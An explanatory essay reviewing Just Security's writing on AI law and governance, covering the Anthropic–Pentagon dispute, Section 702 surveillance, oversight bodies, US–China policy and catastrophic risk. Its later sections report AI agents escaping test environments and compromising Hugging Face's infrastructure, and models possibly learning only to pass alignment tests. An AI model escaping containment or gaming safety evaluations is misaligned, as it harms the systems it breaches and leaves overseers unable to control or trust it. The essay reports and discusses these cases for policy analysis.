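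The loss exposes a gap in the Just Security articles. Bridgeman discussed only § 3252. Koh and co-authors said Hegseth had exceeded both laws, but they quoted the definition of a supply chain risk only from § 3252. Koh was then one of the lawyers on a brief in the litigation for former national security officials. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one, by Thayer, supporting the government.

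On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words showed that it had different threats in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it has admitted that it has no legal basis for telling its contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

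### Goodman and Weissmann on Section 702

Goodman and Weissmann published *Claude and the Constitution* in Just Security on 27 March, the day after Lin's injunction. They left the legality of the designation to others and used Anthropic's court filings as clues to how the government might want to use AI. Most of the article consists of 37 questions for members of Congress to ask officials before renewing Section 702.

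Under Section 702, a special court approves a whole programme for collecting foreigners' emails, texts and calls, usually for a year at a time, instead of issuing a warrant for each target. This is legally allowed because the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, does not protect foreigners outside the United States. But foreigners write to Americans, so the database also contains Americans' messages. The FBI can search for those messages without a warrant, within limits that Congress tightened in 2024.

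Both authors wrote that, having worked in government, they believed the programme had "historically" been an indispensable tool for detecting foreign threats. But they argued that the government was now rapidly expanding its use of AI in surveillance, and that people had more reason to distrust the government because courts had repeatedly found that the Trump administration had violated Americans' political freedoms and privacy rights.

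Goodman and Weissmann's first questions follow from the Anthropic dispute. They asked when the Pentagon thinks mass surveillance of Americans is lawful, if it would not accept a ban on it. They also asked why the military, which may act inside the country only in very narrow circumstances, would need to watch Americans at all, and whether the surveillance court has received a full description of the AI systems used under Section 702. They wanted to avoid a repeat of the bulk collection of telephone records that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, which was the subject of one of Just Security's first debates.

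None of this shows that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance. A buyer can reject a restriction because it objects to any supplier having a veto, which is how Hegseth explained the refusal. With evidence of this kind, asking questions is more appropriate than making accusations.

### From location records to AI

The constitutional part of the article starts with two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), which concerned a GPS tracker, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that a record of someone's public movements reveals a great deal about their family, politics, religion and sex life. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court quoted that passage when it ruled that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by obtaining months of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The suspect had a right to expect privacy in those records even though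 a phone company had gathered them for business reasons.

Goodman and Weissmann discussed these rulings alongside Anthropic's account of what AI can do. Amodei had pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself, but AI can assemble such records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a court declaration that people expect little privacy on a public street, but AI could combine millions of camera feeds to track a whole population in real time.

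If the harm in *Carpenter* came from how much the combined records revealed, it should not matter much whether one phone company compiled them or an AI system assembled them from many sources. Goodman and Weissmann put this to Congress as a question, which remains open. *Carpenter* was about how the government obtained the records, so a government lawyer could answer that the agencies bought their data legally and that analysing data they already hold is not a new search.

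Goodman and Weissmann also raise the possibility that Claude could gather information as well as analyse it. The Fourth Amendment applies to a private company when it collects information as the government's agent. Kaplan had warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, so they asked whether the Pentagon planned to use AI for collection and whether its lawyers had considered the consequences.

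### Purchased data and OpenAI's contract

Goodman's clearest stated view on AI policy concerns commercial data. He and Weissmann wrote that even if it is constitutional for the government to buy such data and analyse it with powerful AI, the practice "would require robust guardrails". They asked whether the Pentagon checks that consumers consented to the sale of their data, and what it does with data sold without consent.

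In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that its staff had received permission to search location data from American devices five times in two and a half years. Goodman and Weissmann took that figure as a baseline and asked for the equivalent figures under President Biden and since Trump's return. They also suggested a law requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress of any significant rise. An official would find a request for figures harder to evade than a general question about privacy. Patel returned to purchased data and intelligence surveillance in two articles for the site in July.

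Goodman and Weissmann also examined OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, in which OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified systems while Anthropic was being shut out. The contract appeared to protect Americans from surveillance, with one clause forbidding "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information. Goodman and Weissmann asked what "unconstrained" means, since read literally, the clause would allow monitoring under almost any constraint.

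Another clause bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance". They asked which unintentional uses that would allow. The word "intentionally" matters because surveillance under Section 702 targets only foreigners abroad but still puts many Americans' messages in a database. The contract goes further than the law in one respect, by extending the ban on deliberate surveillance to commercially acquired personal data. But it also allows domestic law enforcement where other laws permit it, and they could not see how this fitted with the rest of the contract.

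They were also concerned about how officials might interpret the contract's reference to a "defined foreign intelligence purpose", and asked whether collecting information on "antifa" would count. Later questions cover surveillance of protesters, members of Congress and candidates, and whether the president claims a constitutional power to continue similar surveillance if Section 702 expires. If so, a vote to end the programme might not end the surveillance.

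### Should the FBI need a warrant?

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April, but Congress evidently extended the deadline, which was 30 April by the time Goodman interviewed Weissmann that month for *Former FBI General Counsel Weissmann on FISA Reforms*. Goodman described three remaining options: renew the programme as it stood, renew it with a warrant requirement for searches involving Americans, or let it lapse. He also directed readers to competing analyses on the site by George Croner and by Elizabeth Goitein and Hannah James. The editors did not add the interview to the AI archive.

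The case for renewal without a warrant rule is partly practical. The FBI receives far more reports of possible threats than it can investigate fully, and it searches the database to find out which ones are serious. At that stage agents often lack probable cause, the evidence a judge needs to issue a warrant. A warrant rule could block the search when it is most useful, and the applications would take up agents', lawyers' and judges' time. The constitutional argument is that the government obtained the messages lawfully by targeting foreigners, so looking through them later is not a separate search.

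Weissmann took the practical objection seriously and called himself "a big fan of 702". He proposed requiring the FBI to get court approval by showing facts that link its request to a real investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. Such applications can be as short as five pages. Goodman pointed out that prosecutors already use orders of this kind to obtain electronic records. Weissmann said Robert Mueller's investigation, which he had worked on, obtained 230 such orders in about 18 months from a single judge, who also handled more than 500 search warrants and her ordinary cases.

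Those figures suggest courts could handle more applications than critics fear. They are less helpful on the triage problem, because Mueller's team already had an established investigation and an agent sorting through tips may not. The FBI might not have even five pages of facts to support some of the searches it wants to make.

Weissmann was more dismissive of the constitutional argument. If a warrant allows agents to search a seized laptop for three things, they may not look for a fourth just because they already have the laptop. In Weissmann's view, keeping a huge store of data and returning to it repeatedly is a continuing search. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this. If it adopted Weissmann's view, the same reasoning would help Goodman and Weissmann's case on AI, since the government could no longer assume it may do whatever it likes with data it already has.

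Goodman then asked whether a warrant rule might help the FBI. If courts later decide that searching the database for Americans requires a warrant, prosecutors who relied on warrantless searches could lose evidence in important cases. Weissmann agreed with this reasoning. When the law is uncertain, he said, the traditional advice to agents is to get a warrant if they can.

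## How has Just Security framed the governance of frontier AI?

Just Security has mostly treated frontier AI as a problem of power and accountability. Its contributors ask who controls the technology, what legal authority governments have over it, and who answers for the harm it does. The editors set out these questions in symposia and series from 2021 on. Before 2026, only a few articles dealt with the danger of an AI system causing a catastrophe. It became a regular subject that year, and contributors applied legal tools to it, such as treaties, outside evaluators and lawsuits.

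### The 2021 and 2023 symposia

Just Security held its first AI symposium in September 2021 with NYU's Reiss Center on Law and Security, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had created to advise on AI and defence. The organisers wanted to know how the law should change to promote innovation while dealing with AI's dangers. According to the Reiss Center's *Responding to AI-Enabled Surveillance and Digital Authoritarianism*, the opening session covered governments that use AI to watch people and suppress dissent. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor and Just Security editor, moderated. The speakers were Ronald Deibert of the Citizen Lab, the legal scholars Olufunmilayo Arewa and Chinmayi Arun, and Eileen Donahoe, a former ambassador on Just Security's advisory board.

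The organisers asked the panel what international law, technical standards bodies and the OECD could do about this, and which legal tools democracies could use. Ten days later, Donahoe published an article on the site about how democracies "must compete" with digital authoritarians. Human rights and rivalry with China were thus discussed together from the start, as one would expect from an event run jointly by a defence commission and a human rights-minded journal.

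Rosen's introduction to the second symposium, published on Just Security in October 2023, was more theoretical. It defined "AI power" as AI's potential "to shape the prospects, options, and attitudes of human beings". Governments have this power when they use AI to track migrants or allocate scarce resources, and companies have it when they use AI to decide what people see and buy. Rosen worried that a few countries and companies controlled the hardware and data needed to build advanced models, and also dominated the debate about how to govern them. The contributors were to ask who benefits from AI power, who may properly exercise it, and what would make its exercise legitimate.

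Rosen's list of risks began with bias and surveillance and ended with a risk to "the fate of humanity itself". Under this definition, an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can be as much of a problem as one that doesn't. Rosen did not ask how to make a system do what its owner wants.

Of the six Just Security articles listed with the introduction, Simon Chesterman's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* was the most pessimistic. Chesterman observed that even pure research had moved into companies, which release products sooner and have to make money. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in under two months while technology companies were cutting their safety teams, so its users were "both beta-testers and guinea pigs". Chesterman saw two ways out. States could cooperate now, or they could wait until a crisis made the need to cooperate clear.

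The other five were less about the companies. Just Security's *Governing Artificial Intelligence Symposium* page summarises three of them. Gavin Wilde argued that states must rethink how they read each other's signals and intentions once AI is involved, or risk catastrophe. John Zerilli presented the use of AI in government as a way to dispense justice at scale. Kayla Blomquist and Keegan McBride wrote that global leadership in AI requires effective regulation and moral legitimacy as well as innovation. Talita de Souza Dias and Rashmin Sagoo proposed international law as a starting point for governance, and Arthur Holland Michel asked whether AI was the right weapon for democracies.

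### Reactions to the 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI models faster. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Just Security published a collection of expert reactions under its own byline the next day. The collection could explain what the memorandum required, but it came out too soon to show whether agencies would comply.

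The site's writers had already spent a year on whether anyone outside a security agency could check what it did with AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey wrote three articles criticising the exemptions from AI rules that governments give their security agencies. They called for more transparency and proposed the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, as a model for oversight. In August 2024 the law professor Ashley Deeks described the "double black box" of national security AI, in which secretive agencies use software that is itself hard to understand. The same concern applies to the memorandum's limits, because agencies would largely be applying them to themselves.

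### Owono and the accountability gap

By 2026 the editors were also asking who checks the companies, and on 28 September Julie Owono opened a series on the "accountability gap." The series is about what should happen when the risks of AI turn into real harm, according to Just Security's *Accountable Artificial Intelligence Series* (2026) page. In *The AI Governance Momentum*, Owono (2026) gave it the goal of describing an accountability mechanism that would work globally and involve more than governments and companies. Owono is on the journal's board of editors, according to Just Security's *Julie Owono* page, so the series is closer to an editorial project than most of the AI coverage.

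Owono had made the underlying argument six months earlier, in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Owono used the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as the main example and criticised both sides. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk looked to many like retaliation. On 25 February, while people were praising Anthropic for standing up to the government, the company dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. Its chief scientist said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

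Since neither side could be trusted to protect the public, Owono proposed a "third way" made up of independent boards, civil society watchdogs, academic labs and councils of users. The model was Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Owono, a founding member, acknowledged its flaws: Meta chose many of the first members, is still the only funder, and must obey the board's rulings on individual cases but not its broader recommendations.

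Most of Owono's seven recommendations would correct those flaws. An AI oversight body should have binding powers, choose its own members from open nominations, and get its money from an industry-wide fund. It should include engineers, scientists and people whom the technology has harmed, not just lawyers. It should also publish how companies respond to its decisions, treat its findings as information that investors need, and act before harm occurs.

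Acting before harm occurs is the hardest of these, and Meta's board offers the least guidance on it. When Meta wrongly removed an anti-scam video posted by the Taiwanese authorities, the board could have it restored, but nobody can undo an AI agent's break-in to another company's network. An AI board would need the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model, and it isn't clear why a company would volunteer for that when its rivals had not. Anthropic's reason for dropping its own pledge applies here too. Owono's plan probably needs the backing of a law, which would again involve the governments that Owono distrusts.

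In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on experience as a member of Meta's board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. In December, Karoum (2026) offered a seven-step plan for governing frontier AI in *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture*, arguing that the technology was outpacing the institutions meant to govern it.

### Racing China or slowing down together

The contributors disagree most openly about China. In November 2024, Keegan McBride and Dean Ball argued that the United States must win the global race in open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, run and modify. The usual argument is that developers worldwide will build on the best free models, and that the country supplying them will gain influence. Ball later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which favoured open models.

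Two years later, the site was publishing arguments for restraint. In an October 2026 article, Ben Vagle compared fear of Chinese AI to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly warned that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles. According to Just Security's summary, Vagle thinks people who expect China to win if America slows down have misread Beijing's capabilities.

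In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) went further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, claiming that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Whether they are right depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. If each most wants to race ahead while the other holds back, and least wants to be left behind, racing is the better choice whatever the other does. Both then end up racing even though both would prefer mutual restraint, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

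If each government prefers a truce to winning a reckless race, because it thinks even the winner might lose control of its own systems, then holding back is the best response to a rival that holds back. But racing may still be the best response to a rival that races, so each side needs good evidence of what the other is doing. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. If they are wrong about verification, the argument for mutual restraint is much weaker, even if both governments fear losing control.

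Vagle's argument supports similar policies to Martin and Kelly's, but for different reasons. If China is well behind, the United States can slow down on its own for a while without falling behind, but the argument for doing so weakens as China catches up. An agreement requires China's consent but not an American lead. McBride and Ball's position does not entirely conflict with either argument, because a country could try to supply the world's most popular open models and still limit how fast its companies train the most powerful ones.

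### What to do about Chinese models

In August 2026, Mark MacCarthy ("Regulate, Don't Ban") and Daniel Remler ("Test, Standardize, Restrict") disagreed over the narrower question of what Washington should do about Chinese models that Americans already use. They are closer to each other than advocates of racing are to advocates of restraint, since regulation can include testing and standards. How much they disagree depends mostly on how far Remler's restrictions would go.

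A government can forbid its agencies or contractors to use an open model, but it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Another article on the site, "The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet", argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little legal room to regulate such models. In March, Joe Khawam took a harder line on a related practice, urging the government to penalize China for "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

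### The turn towards catastrophic risk

Just Security had published warnings about AI disasters before 2026, including a March 2025 article by Janet Egan and Cole Salvador about avoiding "AI's Chernobyl moment". Anthropic's Mythos model led the site to cover the subject regularly. On 29 April 2026, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat wrote about the "governance gap" that Mythos had exposed. Teddy Nemeroff followed on 8 May with "Too Dangerous to Deploy", and on 13 June Justin Hendrix wrote about the model's recall and Washington's "missing AI safety playbook".

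These headlines are about what the government lacked, not how the model works. Rosenblat also gave President Trump some credit in June for drawing "the right map" for AI oversight, but said he had "stopped at the trailhead". By October the discussion had widened to other countries. Bulelani Jili used Mythos to raise questions about who gets access to frontier AI and whether institutions have the capacity to deal with it. Rosen had raised a similar question in 2023 about who holds AI power.

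Events over the summer added to the alarm. LawAI (2026), a research institute on AI law, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) described how, by late September, a number of researchers and industry leaders thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing its development.

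Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argued that the company leaders' warnings demanded urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh had argued in March that the government was unlawfully punishing Anthropic. The two positions are compatible, because a government may have strong reasons to regulate AI companies and still have no right to punish one of them for its views.

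In 2023, Chesterman expected a crisis to change states' minds about cooperating. They had not cooperated in advance, and Koh and Walton were writing in the middle of something like that crisis. The editors also gave the subject more room. The site estimates a reading time of 23 minutes for Koh and Walton's article and 25 for the second part of Martin and Kelly's, roughly twice the time for an article at its usual limit of 2,500 words.

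### Who evaluates the evaluators?

In September the heads of several frontier companies called for outside organisations to assess the risks from inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and others replied in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted every frontier company to bring in outside evaluators, but only under certain conditions. No AI company should own an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Evaluators should keep full editorial control over their reports and disclose what access they had. Companies should also use more than one organisation and let them say publicly where they disagree.

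Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation would produce meaningful oversight, and concluded that a viable and transparent system needed more. This resembles Owono's concern about Meta's board, that a company that chooses its overseers and decides what they may see can end up with approval that only looks independent.

Cotra raises a more basic difficulty: independent evaluators are only useful if they know what to measure, and nobody yet has a settled method for measuring loss of control. Companies report how their models score on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests. Companies also rarely make structured claims about safety that an outsider could prove false. Cotra thinks evaluators have a valuable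 role but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support. This is a serious problem for Martin and Kelly as well as for Aswad, because an inspector might be able to count chips or confirm that a training run has stopped, but cannot yet certify that a model is safe.

### Weil on making companies pay

Lawsuits might avoid part of the difficulty of predicting harm, because a court can act after the harm occurs. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposed three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil teaches law at Touro University and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, regards liability as perhaps the best tool for shaping AI developers' decisions.

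Under current American law, a person harmed by an AI agent will usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company's carelessness in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding the system caused the harm. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo explained that this is difficult because there are few settled norms of reasonable AI safety against which to judge a company. Under the alternative, strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Calo doubted that courts that regard AI as socially useful would impose strict liability on its makers, but he thought negligence law could still push companies towards better testing.

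Catastrophic risk creates a separate problem because the threat of damages does too little to discourage it. No company could pay for a disaster that cost trillions of dollars, and in the worst case no court would be left to order payment. In a 2024 paper on tort law and AI, Weil suggested making companies pay for such risks in advance, through punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse.

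Suppose, for example, that AI agents cause 10,000 incidents costing $10 million each, and that on average one in 10,000 such incidents would become a trillion-dollar disaster. Spreading the trillion dollars over all the incidents would add $100 million to the cost of each. A company would then face a cost of $110 million per incident instead of $10 million, and would have a reason to spend much more on prevention. The weak point is the one-in-10,000 figure, because a judge or jury would have to estimate how likely an unprecedented disaster was, which is close to the problem Cotra describes.

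Weil's opponents object to new liability rules for different reasons. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) replied to Kevin Frazier, who supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Frazier feared that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers, and thought it too early to apply ordinary tort law to AI. Weil thought it dangerous to block state regulation before anything had replaced it. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law could already do much of what new rules would do.

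Two other contributors described related gaps in the law. Bahrad Sokhansanj pointed out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, which may not be true when an AI agent does it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, found that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of the underlying models. Just Security also covered a lawsuit by four nonprofits that did not want to wait for harm and compensation, and asked a court to freeze frontier development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI.

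### Law first, engineering rarely

Eleven titles in Just Security's AI archive contain "governance" or "governing", while none contains "alignment" or "interpretability", the study of what goes on inside a model. Titles are only a rough guide to the archive's priorities, and an article on Mythos or sandbox breakouts may well explain technical matters. Still, it would be hard to learn from the archive how researchers try to make a model safe, or how well their methods work.

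This division of labour is reasonable for a law journal, whose writers notice obstacles that engineers may miss. Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane, for example, wrote about how uncertainty over antitrust law affects AI companies that want to work together on security, and a later article argued that any state could make such cooperation legal. But proposals for audits, treaties and damages tend to rest on the assumption that somebody can measure the danger, and that assumption is weakest for loss of control.

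### Does the site lean one way?

A sceptic could find signs of a liberal slant at Just Security. Its donors include Open Society Foundations, and its trackers follow legal challenges to the Trump administration and what the editors call the "erosion of oversight and accountability". Patel, its most frequent author on surveillance, works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal legal institute.

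However, the AI articles do not divide neatly by party. Under Biden, the site published several articles criticising the Department of Homeland Security's automated systems, and one by Patel and Toomey attacking exemptions for security agencies. It also published Ball before he joined the Trump administration, and four articles that McBride wrote or co-wrote, including "Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race". In July 2025, it published an article by Frazier, who opposed Weil on the moratorium, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre.

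These disagreements are good evidence against the charge that the editors publish only one side on AI. They are weaker evidence against a complaint about professional background, because most of the people on either side are lawyers, policy analysts or former officials, and few build or test AI models for a living.
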